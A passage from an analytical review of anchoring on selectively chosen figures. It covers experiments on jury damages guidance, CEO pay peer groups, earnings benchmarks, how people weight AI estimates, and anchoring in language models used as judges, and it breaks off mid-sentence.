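The article halved the gap between the outer columns, but only by removing the effect of the high number. The low number still reduced the median by $250,000. Even the improvement for the high number is doubtful, because a second analysis found that the $10 million had no reliable effect in the first place.

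The article also raised the median by $250,000 among judges who had seen no television figure. Rachlinski and colleagues call this an unintended effect, but it may have been an improvement. Of the three injuries, the amputated leg is the most like an amputated arm, and the median rose nearly to the award for the leg. If the change was an improvement, it was because the article's middle case was a good comparison. An article that mentioned only the thumb would also have been true, but it would have given the judges a worse comparison.

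### A trial of representative and biased sets

*The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (Bavli and Mozer, 2019) reports the closest test of how the choice of comparison figures affects damages. Critics of guidance from earlier cases had warned that a court might pick the wrong cases and distort the award, so Bavli and Mozer varied how representative the earlier awards were.

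Their first experiment had 5,458 online participants, each of whom acted as a juror in one of two cases. In the airbag case, a manufacturer had concealed a defect, a driver had suffered a severe brain injury, and jurors set punitive damages. In the river case, a company had dumped waste that gave a 29-year-old woman a fatal cancer, and jurors set damages for pain and suffering. Participants were divided into 22 groups of about 250. Two control groups got no information about earlier awards. The other groups read that the judge had told them about awards in similar cases, as guidance they could ignore. These groups saw either a set of five awards, the lowest and highest awards, or an average.

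Bavli and Mozer made up the awards from the answers of 400 people in a pilot study. Each representative set was centred on the median answer. They scaled the biased sets down until the centre matched the 30th percentile, to imitate a court that had chosen its comparisons badly. The lists and ranges also came in narrow and wide versions.

| Set of earlier awards | River case | Airbag case |
|---|---|---|
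| Representative, narrow | $1.12m to $4.7m, centre $2m | $500,000 to $1m, centre $1m |
| Representative, wide | $200,000 to $15m, centre $2m | $10,000 to $10m, centre $1m |
| Biased, narrow | $560,000 to $2.35m, centre $1m | $50,000 to $100,000, centre $100,000 |
| Biased, wide | $100,000 to $7.5m, centre $1m | $1,000 to $1m, centre $100,000 |

A second experiment, with 2,521 people, tested upward bias. It used only lists, and the awards in the biased lists were about three times those in the representative lists. In the river case, for example, the biased lists were centred on $6 million instead of $2 million.

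In both experiments, the biased sets moved awards in the direction of the bias. The representative sets didn't change the median award, but their effect on other measures of award size was inconsistent. The average of the awards' logarithms, which gives very large awards less influence, often rose. Bavli and Mozer suggest that the top figure in a list may act as an anchor.

Guidance generally made awards less scattered. The exception was in the first experiment, where some wide sets of earlier awards increased the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, probably because they were more scattered than the control group's awards. The clearest benefit was a drop in very large awards. In the airbag case, 5.2 percent of the control group awarded $50 million or more, compared with 0.9 percent of people who saw earlier awards. In the river case, guidance reduced the share of awards of $100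 million or more from 4.1 to 1.3 percent.

Narrow sets influenced people more than wide ones, and biased narrow sets lowered awards further than biased wide sets with the same centre. Bavli and Mozer consider this a sensible response, since five awards that agree are better evidence than five that don't. That is true if the court picked the five without regard to their size. But a party who picks five high awards from a long record will usually end up with five similar numbers, which agree because of how he chose them. Jurors who don't know this will make a selection error, and may also give the figures too much weight because they seem to agree.

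### Whether accuracy improved

Bavli and Mozer conclude that guidance made awards more accurate, even when it came from biased sets. They measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the "correct" award:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The experiments use the control group's median award as the correct one. This assumes that the median award from people without guidance is right, but some such assumption is unavoidable when nobody knows the true value of an injury. Guidance reduced the error in every condition of both experiments, although two of the reductions in the second could have been chance.

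Squaring the errors gives extreme awards a large influence on the mean. In the airbag case, the control group's mean squared error was 146 trillion squared dollars, after Bavli and Mozer had reduced every award above $50 million to that amount. Thirteen of the 249 people in the group were at that limit. Each missed the correct award of $1 million by $49 million, which is 2,401 trillion when squared. Averaged over the whole group, those thirteen errors contribute about 125 trillion of the 146 trillion, or 86 percent.

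So the main test mostly measures whether guidance prevents outlandish awards. A downward-biased set can also pass it very easily. A rule that awarded every plaintiff nothing would miss by $1 million each time, for a squared error of 1 trillion, less than 1 percent of the control group's.

Bavli and Mozer knew that outliers could mislead, so they also ran tests that were less sensitive to them. For the narrow sets, they reduced awards above the 90th percentile to $5 million in the airbag case and $10 million in the river case, and they tried plain distances instead of squared ones. Guidance still improved accuracy. These checks still favour guidance that lowers awards, because an airbag award can now be too high by up to $4 million but too low by only $1 million. The upward-biased lists in the second experiment don't have that advantage, and most of them improved accuracy too.

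Even a biased set of comparisons therefore seems able to bring one juror's award closer to the norm. How much this would help in a real court is less certain. Participants earned 20 to 30 cents, read a short summary and decided alone, so their unguided awards may have been more erratic than a jury's. Courts can also reduce excessive awards. But deliberation doesn't necessarily moderate jurors. Bavli and Mozer cite a study by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman in which 27 percent of juries that awarded money gave at least as much as their most generous member had favoured before deliberating.

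### Errors that add up

Reducing the error of each award doesn't guarantee a better result over many awards. Suppose awards made without guidance are right on average but have a standard deviation of $100,000. A party supplies comparisons that reduce the standard deviation to $40,000 but make awards $30,000 too high on average. The last column shows the effect of representative comparisons that reduce the spread by the same amount. All figures are invented.

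| Mean squared error | No guidance | Biased guidance | Representative guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One award | 10,000 | 1,600 + 900 = 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Average of 100 independent awards | 100 | 16 + 900 = 916 | 16 |

Biased guidance reduces the error in a single award by three quarters but makes the error in the average of 100 awards nine times as large. Random errors partly cancel out in the average, which divides the variance by 100, but averaging any number of awards does not reduce a bias in one direction.

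Biased guidance makes the average less accurate when:

number of awards > (variance without guidance − variance with guidance) ÷ bias²

Here the ratio is 8,400 ÷ 900, or about 9.3, so the average becomes worse once there are ten or more awards. For a single award, the bias would have to exceed about 92 to do more harm than good.

The calculation that matters depends on who bears the errors. An injured person gets only one award and may well prefer a small, predictable bias to a large random error. A manufacturer facing 100 similar claims pays the total. Without guidance, random variation typically moves that total about $1 million from the correct amount. With biased guidance, the manufacturer should expect to pay $3 million too much. If the comparisons were too low, it should expect to pay $3 million too little, and the penalty would do less to deter future defects.

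Bavli and Mozer argue that an award should be judged by its distance from the correct one, whether that distance comes from bias or variance. That is reasonable for a single plaintiff, but not for insurance premiums or deterrence, which depend on the total of all awards.

An insurer is well placed to cause this kind of harm because it defends many similar claims and can quote from a file of low awards in each, while most plaintiffs go to court once. Its comparisons would do net harm to the overall level of compensation if courts kept using them, nobody offset them, and the accumulated bias outweighed the reduction in random error. If plaintiffs' lawyers kept a file of high awards, the biases might cancel out on average, but individual awards could still vary more, as sentences did when the prosecution and defence demands were far apart.

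Even in a single case, no guidance may be the wrong baseline for judging biased guidance. If the court could have used a representative set of awards, using the biased set instead increased the error from 1,600 to 2,500. An experiment that compares biased guidance only with no guidance won't measure that increase. Bavli and Mozer's design allows a comparison with representative sets, but their argument for guidance depends mainly on the comparison with no guidance.

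The bias can also grow, because new awards become comparisons in later cases. Suppose a party always quotes awards $60,000 above the recent average, and jurors give them a weight of 0.5. The first round of awards is $30,000 too high. In the next round the quoted awards are $90,000 too high, so the new awards are $45,000 too high, and over further rounds the bias approaches $60,000. Peter Schuck, whom Bavli and Mozer quote, similarly objected that compensation schedules based on past awards would compound earlier distortions.

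### One award, a range or the whole list

The wide representative list in the river case contained awards of $200,000, $500,000, $2 million, $10 million and $15 million. Someone could truthfully quote several quite different figures from it. The table shows the effect on a juror whose own estimate is $2 million and who gives the quoted figure a weight of 0.3.

| What she hears | Figure | Her award |
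|---|---|---|
| The lowest award | $200,000 | $1.46m |
| The median | $2m | $2m |
| The mean | $5.54m | $3.06m |
| The highest award | $15m | $5.9m |

The range, $200,000 to $15 million, at least shows her how much awards vary, so she is less likely to take one of them as typical. But it doesn't show where most of them fall. If she aims for the middle of the range, she will award $7.6 million, although the full list shows that three of the five juries awarded $2 million or less.

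The experimental evidence on these formats is thinner. Michael Saks and colleagues compared several in 1997. According to Bavli and Mozer, jurors in that study who saw a range of earlier awards, an average with a range, or a set of examples gave less variable awards, with little or no change in size. A cap did poorly, sometimes making awards larger and more variable. Saks and colleagues used pilot studies to match the earlier awards to the cases, so their results don't show how well each format protects jurors from a biased selection.

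Bavli and Mozer generally found no significant difference between showing jurors an average, a range or a list of earlier awards, though they caution that the large variation in jurors' awards may have hidden one. The average tended to reduce the spread more than the other two did. Jurors who saw one number may have assumed that the earlier awards were all close to it. If so, an average, like a narrow set, risks making the evidence look more consistent than it is. Bavli and Mozer didn't test the most obvious trick, quoting one award picked for its size and leaving out the rest.

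A full list also depends on which cases count as similar. An insurer could define "similar" so narrowly that only five low awards qualify, and then disclose all five. Bavli and Mozer suggest giving jurors a short summary of the facts of each earlier case. A juror setting damages for an arm injury could then see that most of the earlier awards were for thumb injuries. She still couldn't see the cases the definition excluded, so the court would need to settle the definition before either side knew which awards it would include.

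## Company figures: firms that choose their own comparisons

A public company setting its chief executive's pay can choose which other companies to list as similar. It uses their pay levels, which are mostly on public record, to set or defend what it pays. In the experiments on damages, the experimenters picked the comparison figures, but company records show which true figures interested parties pick when they can choose freely.

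### How a peer group sets a target

In large American companies, the personnel department usually proposes the chief executive's pay, a board committee revises it, often with a consultant's help, and the full board approves it. The committee commonly compares the proposal with pay at a "peer group" of companies it says it competes with for executives. It then aims for a percentile of that group's pay, most often the median. In 2006, for example, Pfizer set its targets at the median of ten drug companies and of about half of the hundred largest American companies, adjusted somewhat for its own size.

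Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, found 429 companies that disclosed their pay target. For total pay, 58 percent aimed at exactly the median and 98 percent at the median or higher. Targets like these would push pay up even if every list of comparison companies were fair, because companies paying less than their target have a reason to raise pay and hardly any aim below the median.

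A pay committee's choice of companies to compare with also affects the median. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine similar companies pay their chief executives $4 million, $5 million and so on up to $12 million. The median is $8 million. If the committee leaves out the two that pay least, the median rises to $9 million. If it instead replaces those two with companies from another industry that pay $13 million and $14 million, the median rises to $10 million. Every figure is true in each case, and a committee that pays the median can say it pays the going rate.

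Richard Grasso ran the New York Stock Exchange from 1995 to 2003 and received a package worth $187 million. The exchange judged his pay against a list of companies such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and AIG. Many of them were far larger than the exchange, and the list included no other stock exchange. The exchange's own pay consultant acknowledged that the list ignored the usual criteria. But executives did move between the exchange and such companies. Grasso's successor came from Citicorp, and a later head of the exchange left to run Merrill Lynch. This case alone can't show whether the list was an excuse for high pay or a fair picture of where the exchange had to look for talent.

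### Which companies get onto the list

A rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, made a larger test possible. For financial years ending on or after 15 December 2006, companies that compare their executives' pay with pay at other companies have had to name those companies. Faulkender and Yang collected the first lists from 657 large and medium-sized companies, which contained 18 names on average.

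Within the same narrow industry, median chief executive pay was $6.2 million at companies chosen as peers and $4.5 million at those not chosen. Company size, rather than a preference for highly paid peers, explains much of this gap, because big companies choose other big companies and big companies pay more. Faulkender and Yang therefore estimated how likely each company was to name each of the others, given their industries, sizes, stock market indices, past exchanges of executives and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. They matched each chosen peer with the unchosen company whose estimated likelihood of being chosen was closest, and compared the two chief executives' pay.

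At the typical company, the chosen peers paid $470,000 more than their matches, or 11 percent. The average difference was much larger, $1.19 million, because a few companies chose very high-paying peers. In 55 percent of companies, most of the chosen peers paid more than their matches, and in 35 percent most paid less. If pay had played no part in the choice, the two shares should have been about equal.

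The difference also varied with the kind of company:

| | Median pay difference if yes | Median pay difference if no |
|---|---|---|
| 16 peers or fewer | $860,000 | $162,000 |
| Chief executive in the job for more than 5.5 years | $776,000 | $130,000 |
| Directors busy with other boards | $776,000 | $248,000 |
| Chief executive also chairs the board | $453,000 | $526,000 |

The result for short lists is what one would expect from deliberate selection. Swapping one low-paying peer for a high-paying one moves the median up by one company. That is a fifth of a list of five but only a twenty-fifth of a list of 25, so a company with a long list has to find many more high-paying peers to get the same effect. The results for long-serving chief executives and distracted directors also fit the idea that selection is worst where oversight is weakest. The last row doesn't fit, although chief executives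 who chaired their boards did have peers with higher salaries and bonuses.

Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011), in *Are all CEOs above average?*, studied 707 companies and reached a similar but milder conclusion. They found that companies mostly choose peers that reflect the market for managers, but the lists still bias pay upward, particularly at companies outside the S&P 500 index of large firms.

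The estimated size of the bias depends on how researchers decide which peers a company should have chosen. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, applied both teams' methods to a larger set of 1,273 companies. Faulkender and Yang's method showed the chosen peers paying 13.3 percent more than expected, while Bizjak and colleagues' method showed them paying 3.7 percent more.

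### Talent or justification

Albuquerque and colleagues think most of the difference is a reward for talent. A board with an unusually good chief executive has to worry about rivals who pay well, and will reasonably name those rivals as peers. Industry and size don't capture this, so an honest choice would look biased in the earlier studies.

They tested the idea by splitting the extra pay at chosen peers into two parts. They predicted one part from signs of the chief executive's talent, which were past results, the size of the companies he had run before and how often the business press mentioned him. They predicted the other from signs of weak oversight, such as defences against takeovers. Both parts were associated with higher pay for the company's own chief executive, though the link with weak oversight didn't appear in every test. The effect of the talent part was between two and almost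 ten times as large. At the top of that range, an increase of one standard deviation in the talent part added $1.81 million to his pay, compared with $184,000 for the same increase in the weak-oversight part.

These measures are rough. Good past results can be luck, and a powerful chief executive may get into the newspapers without being talented. If oversight is measured less accurately than talent, the oversight part will also look smaller than it is. Later results support the split, because the talent part was associated with better results in later years and the oversight part wasn't.

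Other findings are harder to explain by talent. *Impression Management and the Biasing of Executive Pay Benchmarks*, by de Vaan and DiPrete, followed more than 1,400 peer groups from 2006 onwards and found that changes to the groups often maintained an upward bias. De Vaan and DiPrete argue that a chief executive's talent changes slowly, so a company that keeps the same chief executive should have little reason to swap poorly paid peers for well-paid ones. A board can still learn that its chief executive is better than it thought, which would be an honest reason for changing the group, but they conclude that talent doesn't generally explain the bias.

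They also argue that a selected comparison can mislead people about the reasons for a decision even when it leads to the right number. Suppose the fair list is the nine companies that pay $4 million to $12 million, and the board believes its chief executive is worth $10 million. It could keep that list and say that it is paying him the third-highest amount out of nine because he is exceptional. Shareholders could then ask for evidence that he is. Or it could use the altered list, on which $10 million is the median and seems to need no defence. The pay is the same in both cases, but with the altered list shareholders don't learn that they are paying for exceptional talent.

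Companies also choose comparisons for their share price, where they benefit from peers that do badly. Faulkender and Yang cite 1996 research by Lewellen and colleagues, who found that managers overstated their company's relative performance by comparing its stock returns with benchmarks that were too low. Competition for talent gives no reason to prefer weak performers. Self-interest would predict this choice as well as the choice of well-paid peers in pay comparisons, although the two findings come from different companies and periods.

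A company can have honest reasons for using one list of peers to set pay and another to judge performance. The firms that might hire away its chief executive aren't always the ones that face the same markets. Albuquerque and colleagues report that about a third of the companies that disclosed peers for pay also disclosed peers for judging performance, and that only 20 to 30 percent of those used the same list for both. When the lists differ, readers should at least ask which companies appear on only one of them.

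### Publishing the names

The SEC wanted its disclosure rule to give investors a clearer picture of executive pay. Shareholders who see a company's list of peers can look up pay at the companies left off it, because those companies publish their pay too. Disclosure should therefore be more likely to discourage selective comparison here than where the omitted figures are private.

Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, followed 763 companies outside finance through the rule's first four years. They used the 2006 peer lists as the baseline. Companies usually choose their peers by March, and the SEC didn't issue the final rule until August 2006, so most of those lists date from before companies knew they would have to publish them. The table gives the average difference in pay between chosen peers and their matches, as a percentage of the average pay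 of the two.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every chosen peer | 14.1% | 15.0% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| Counting each company once | 17.2% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 18.2% |

The difference grew by a statistically significant 2.9 points when every peer counts equally, a method that gives companies with long lists more influence. The change could easily be chance when each company counts once. Faulkender and Yang conclude that selection intensified, and their other tests support this. Companies added better-paid peers and dropped worse-paid ones. Between 2006 and 2009, total pay at the median chosen peer rose by about $500,000 on average, while average pay across the 900 companies in the two indices they studied fell by about $460,000. The average target stayed at the 56th percentile, so companies did not compensate by aiming lower on the new lists.

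The evidence that disclosure failed to end the practice is therefore good, but the evidence that it made the practice worse is weaker. Every company that used peers came under the rule at the same time, so there is no comparison group without disclosure, and a financial crisis occurred in the middle of the period. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2006, so some companies may have chosen peers more fairly than usual that spring. In later years, more companies compared themselves with long lists from consultants' surveys without naming the members, and Faulkender and Yang had to leave those lists out.

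In a 2011 study, Bizjak and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that disclosure had reduced the bias. This may be compatible with Faulkender and Yang's result. Both teams found that companies' peers were closer to them in size after the rule. In Faulkender and Yang's data, the share of peers with between half and twice the company's sales rose from 50 to 54 percent. Shareholders can easily see that a peer is five times too big, but they need a statistical model to see that the list favours high-paying companies among those of the right size. Companies may have corrected the bias in size and kept the bias towards high pay because it was harder to spot, though neither study tested this.

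Closer supervision seems to have helped somewhat. The increase in bias was limited to companies with weaker oversight, such as those where institutional investors held few shares or directors sat on many other boards. Financial companies, which Faulkender and Yang left out of their main analysis, became less biased in 2008 and 2009, when the public was angry about bankers' pay and the government capped top salaries at banks it had rescued. Shareholder complaints alone did not have this effect, and the companies that received them had more biased lists than others both before and after the rule.

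De Vaan and DiPrete go further and argue that the rule helped companies justify high pay, because an official list of peers makes it look like the result of a proper procedure. That is plausible, but it depends on what shareholders believe, and their data cover only companies' choices.

### Whether boards discount the list

All of this is evidence that companies choose figures selectively. Whether those figures influence anyone is a separate question, and the answer depends on the reader. In Faulkender and Yang's first study, when median chief executive pay among a company's chosen peers was 1 percent higher, its own chief executive's pay was 0.58 percent higher. The median for all companies of similar size in the same industry had almost no additional relation to his pay. This correlation could mean that the chosen peers strongly influenced the board, but it could also arise if the board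 had already settled on a generous package and then chose peers to match it.

Bizjak and colleagues found that pay rises closed only about a third of the gap between a chief executive's pay and his peers' pay. They take this as a sign that boards use their own judgement. In the weighting formula, boards gave the peer group a weight of about one third.

A partial discount protects a company less than it seems to if the board repeats the comparison every year. Suppose a chief executive earns $6 million, which is also the median of a fair list, and the committee's chosen list has a median of $6.6 million. Closing a third of the gap adds $200,000 in the first year. If the committee does the same again with the remaining gap, it adds another $133,000. After five years he earns about $520,000 more than the fair median, or 87 percent of the whole distortion, even though the committee never closed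 more than a third of the gap at once. (This assumes that pay at the peers stays the same.)

Selective peer choices most easily mislead companies that took no part in them. If company A names company B as a peer, and B has raised its CEO's pay by choosing well-paid peers, A's board sees only that B pays a lot. Boone and Paz (2023), in *Peer group comparisons and pay spillovers in the CEO labor market*, asked whether CEO pay at A then rises too. The April 2026 version uses peer groups from 2006 to 2023, with about 1,000 companies a year, and is the newest evidence on the subject.

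Company A and its peer B might both pay their chief executives well because their industry is booming, so a correlation between their pay would not show that one affects the other. Boone and Paz calculated how much more B's chosen peers pay than the peers a statistical model predicts for it. They then used only the part of B's pay that goes with this excess, assuming that B's choice of peers is unrelated to anything unmeasured about A. When that part raised average pay among a company's peers by 10 percent, the company's chief executive got between 5.1 and 8.8 percent more.

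This happened even at companies with good oversight and no sign of having chosen their peers selectively. Boone and Paz had considered whether boards recognise inflated figures and filter them out, and on this evidence boards mostly don't. The effect may have been smaller where shareholders had stronger rights, but that difference was not always statistically significant.

The assumption about B's choice could be wrong. If companies with star executives name one another, B may have chosen well-paid peers because its chief executive is a star, and A may pay well because it has one too. Boone and Paz checked this in several ways, including tests that used only changes over time. They also compared the peers A had named with similar companies it hadn't named. If the cause were general competition for executives, both groups should affect A's pay about equally, but the named peers had a significantly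 stronger effect. This result doesn't completely rule out competition, because a company may name the rivals it competes with most directly.

The effect can also feed on itself, as biased damage awards do when they become comparisons in later cases. Suppose selective lists directly raise every company's pay by 1 percent, and every company then raises its pay by a fixed share of any rise among its peers. The final increase is:

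1% ÷ (1 − share passed on)

With a share of 0.51, the low end of Boone and Paz's range, pay ends up about 2 percent higher, which is double the direct effect. With 0.88, it ends up more than 8 percent higher. That is hard to believe for a whole economy and suggests that the high end doesn't apply to every company and every kind of rise. A company that chose its peers for a good reason, such as keeping a talented chief executive, would contribute to the increase just as much as one that chose them for a bad reason.

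### Last year's earnings

When a company announces its profits, most readers compare them with last year's. The company can still choose the comparison, because last year's profit can have more than one true value, depending on whether the company includes unusual items.

A manager who wants to report growth has an incentive to mention last year's one-off gains and leave out last year's one-off losses. Suppose a company earned $90 million this year and $100 million last year, $20 million of which came from selling a factory. Profit fell by 10 percent, but if the announcement mentions the sale, readers can compare $90 million with $80 million and see a rise of 12.5 percent. Now suppose the company instead lost $20 million on the sale, which reduced last year's profit to $80 million. Profit rose by 12.5 percent, but if the announcement mentions the loss, readers can compare $90 million with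 the $100 million the company would otherwise have earned and see a fall of 10 percent.

Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found evidence that managers strategically choose which of last year's figures to present. They also found more tentative evidence that investors used the figure they were given, even when it mixed ordinary profits with items unlikely to recur.

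Relying on the manager's figure is more clearly a mistake here than it is with executive pay, where nobody knows what a chief executive is worth. The company can't sell the same factory twice, so last year's gain on it should have almost no weight in a forecast of future profits. Schrand and Walther say that this reliance caused the shares to be mispriced between the announcement and the publication of the full accounts. They found no evidence that managers took advantage of the mispricing, so the managers' motive is uncertain, though they might just have wanted a good headline.

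Share prices reflect many things at once, so experiments are a better way to study how individual readers respond. *Investors' Evaluations of Strategic Prior-Period Benchmark Disclosures in Earnings Announcements* reports an experiment in which a clear description of last year's one-off gain or loss changed how investors used last year's profit to judge this year's. The effect was probably unintentional. Investors had limited memory of the earlier event, so they didn't fully allow for it without the description.

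A company can therefore influence its readers by leaving out something they have already been told. An investor who read last year's accounts has seen the sale of the factory and needs only to remember it, unlike the overseer, who heard only one of five error rates. If memory is the problem, it would be better to require companies to repeat the amount of any large one-off gain or loss beside last year's profit, so that the manager no longer decides which ones readers remember. A general warning that companies choose flattering comparisons would do little to help investors remember.

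## Numbers supplied by AI: experiments on people and on language models

Pathologists, doctors and home sellers may now see an AI system's estimate before they finalize their own. Like a listing price, the AI's estimate is usually informative. Researchers can often work out roughly how much weight an AI's estimates deserve by comparing them with the truth, which they can't do with a prosecutor's demand.

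Most experiments test only whether people follow an AI when it is wrong. As with Maryland's sentencing worksheets, following it isn't necessarily a mistake if the AI is usually right and people can't tell which answers are wrong. People can also give too much weight to a figure that turns out to be correct. Suppose a user's own estimate is 20, the AI's is 30, and both are typically off by 5. She should answer 25. If she answers 30, she has given the AI's estimate too much weight, even if 30 turns out to be correct.

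Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, expressed over-weighting as a formula for yes-or-no questions. In a simplified form:

odds after advice = odds from own evidence × (odds from the AI's answer)^β

A user who weighs the AI's answer correctly has a β of 1, and anchoring on the answer means a β above 1. Suppose an AI that is right 80 percent of the time answers "yes", which gives odds of 4 to 1 for "yes". If the user's own evidence gives odds of 5 to 1 for "no", she should still answer "no", because the combined odds are 5 to 4 for "no". With a β of 1.5, she treats the AI's odds as 8 to 1 and answers "yes" instead.

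Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, which isn't enough on its own to determine β. They report that giving people more time to decide reduced anchoring. In a second experiment, they gave people extra time when the AI had low confidence and explained why. This helped people reject the AI's wrong answers, but overall accuracy was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time.

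### Pathologists and tumour cells

Numerical estimates let researchers measure directly how much weight people give to a supplied number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI's percentage on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and much too high or too low on the rest.

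| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

On average, people were more accurate with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues treat the positive weight on its estimate, 0.44 overall, as evidence of anchoring bias, but a useful estimate should get a positive weight. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 assessments and further away in 234, so the two were about equally accurate, and the AI's estimate should have had a weight of about 0.5.

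The experts also seem to have distinguished good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away.

These weights are less certain than they look, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. Suppose 40 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert first estimates 60 percent, and the AI's figure is 42. Two weeks later she looks again, ignores the AI and estimates 45. Her estimate has moved 15 of the 18 points towards the AI's figure, which gives an apparent weight of 0.83. If her errors on the two occasions were unrelated and the AI was about as accurate as she was, the analysis would give her first estimate and the AI's figure roughly equal weights, somewhat below 0.5, even if she had ignored the AI every time.

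Experts probably repeat some of their errors, which would make the apparent weight smaller, so some of the 0.44 is likely to be real. Their improved accuracy also suggests that they used the AI, though practice might have helped. The same doubt applies to the higher weight under time pressure, because rushed first estimates contain more error and a fresh look would tend to move people further from them even without an AI.

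Average error can also fall without improving decisions at a threshold, which matter more to a laboratory that needs at least 25 percent tumour cells for a DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts moved their first estimate across that threshold to the same side as the AI's. This corrected 29 mistakes and created 38. The difference could easily be chance, and a second look alone would have produced some of these changes.

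The 38 new mistakes are 7 percent of all assisted assessments, close to the 6 to 11 percent that Rosbach and colleagues cite from other medical fields. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may also have used it too little when it was right.

### Advice assigned at random

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) varies the advice to separate its influence from the effect of having a second chance to choose. Participants chose a pension portfolio, saw a recommendation from one of two AI models and could then revise their choice. If they were merely reconsidering, they should have moved about as much towards the recommendation they hadn't seen as towards the one they had. Instead, they followed the one they had seen, so the advice itself must have influenced them.

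Participants did not necessarily follow the advice too far. Those whose own portfolio offered a worse return for its risk than the recommended one gave the advice more weight, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They may have recognised better advice or been less sure of their own choice.

People don't clearly give more weight to an AI's number than to a person's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts and revised them after getting advice. They gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to both a personal AI and a human expert. The 95 percent confidence interval for the expert's weight, 0.37 to 0.71, includes all three estimates. A different calculation gives weights of 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. Forecasts were more accurate on average after the advice.

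Family doctors who saw an AI's estimate of a patient's cancer risk gave it an average weight of about 0.54, according to a 2022 study that Rosbach and colleagues describe. They contrast such figures with the weight of about 0.3 that people typically give advice. But the research on advice described earlier suggests that people usually give advice too little weight, so the higher weights for AI are weak evidence that people trust AI too much.

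How much weight people give an AI's estimates also depends on how accurate they believe the system is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. Someone who believed the AI was 90 percent accurate gave its recommendations about 0.10 more weight than a similar person who believed it was 60 percent accurate. People who were more confident in their own judgement gave them less weight. These are correlations, but they fit the experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate. The choice of which accuracy figure to show users may therefore influence how much weight they give all of the system's later estimates.

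### Automated house valuations

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated valuation called the Zestimate, which both buyers and sellers can see. Homes with higher Zestimates sell for more, but this may be because the algorithm and the buyers both reflect the same local information. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) used an upgrade of the algorithm to separate out the Zestimate's own effect on prices. The upgrade produced a second valuation of the same home for the same date. Sale prices differed by 2.22 percent between matched groups of homes. For small homes, which cost about $50,000 on average, the difference was as large as 7.5 percent.

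On the average home in the data, 2.22 percent is about $8,600, far more than the $117 to $163 that sellers gained by over-pricing. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different changes in different numbers. A larger effect for the Zestimate would still make sense, because buyers have less reason to suspect it than a listing price, which they know the seller chose. Buyers and sellers may also both use the Zestimate, which leaves neither with an independent figure to challenge it. The percentage difference in sale prices doesn't show whether the Zestimate gets too much weight, because that depends on how accurate it is.

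*Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) argues that overestimates and underestimates in automated valuations can push the market in the same direction, and cites studies in which sellers mostly listed their homes above the Zestimate. One possible reason is that sellers can quote the valuation when it is high and ignore it when it is low. Even if the algorithm were unbiased, the valuations quoted to buyers would then be too high on average. When sale prices feed into later valuations, the error can persist, as it can with damage awards.

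### Language models as judges

Companies increasingly use language models to score or approve written work, including the output of other models. A model's instructions may include the score from an earlier round, which could anchor the new one.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models. The models scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, where 4 was enough for acceptance. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, they also read that the text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a particular score, which the experimenters had drawn at random from the range below 4. The table gives the average change in the score and in the share of texts that reached 4.

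| Model | Change in score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.03 | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.01 (could be chance) | +4.2 (could be chance) |

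When texts are accepted or rejected at a threshold, a small change in scores can greatly change how many are accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by less than a point, but its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Among the Llama models, the smallest model's scores shifted most and the middle one's least, so resistance to anchoring did not consistently increase with size.

The number itself caused only part of these changes. When Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score one creative text repeatedly, the average score was 5.0 with no extra information, 4.8 when the prompt said the text was a revision, and 4.4 when the prompt also gave an earlier score and the attempt number. Yet changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference to the first digit of the new score. If the rest of the score behaved the same way, an anchoring index, which compares high anchors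 with low ones, would be close to zero. GPT-4.1 may have treated any earlier score below 4 as a sign that the text had failed before.

On a different text, a summary, the number did matter. Each additional point in the earlier score added about 0.27 points to GPT-4.1's new one, which is a weight of 0.27. The experimenters tried two remedies:

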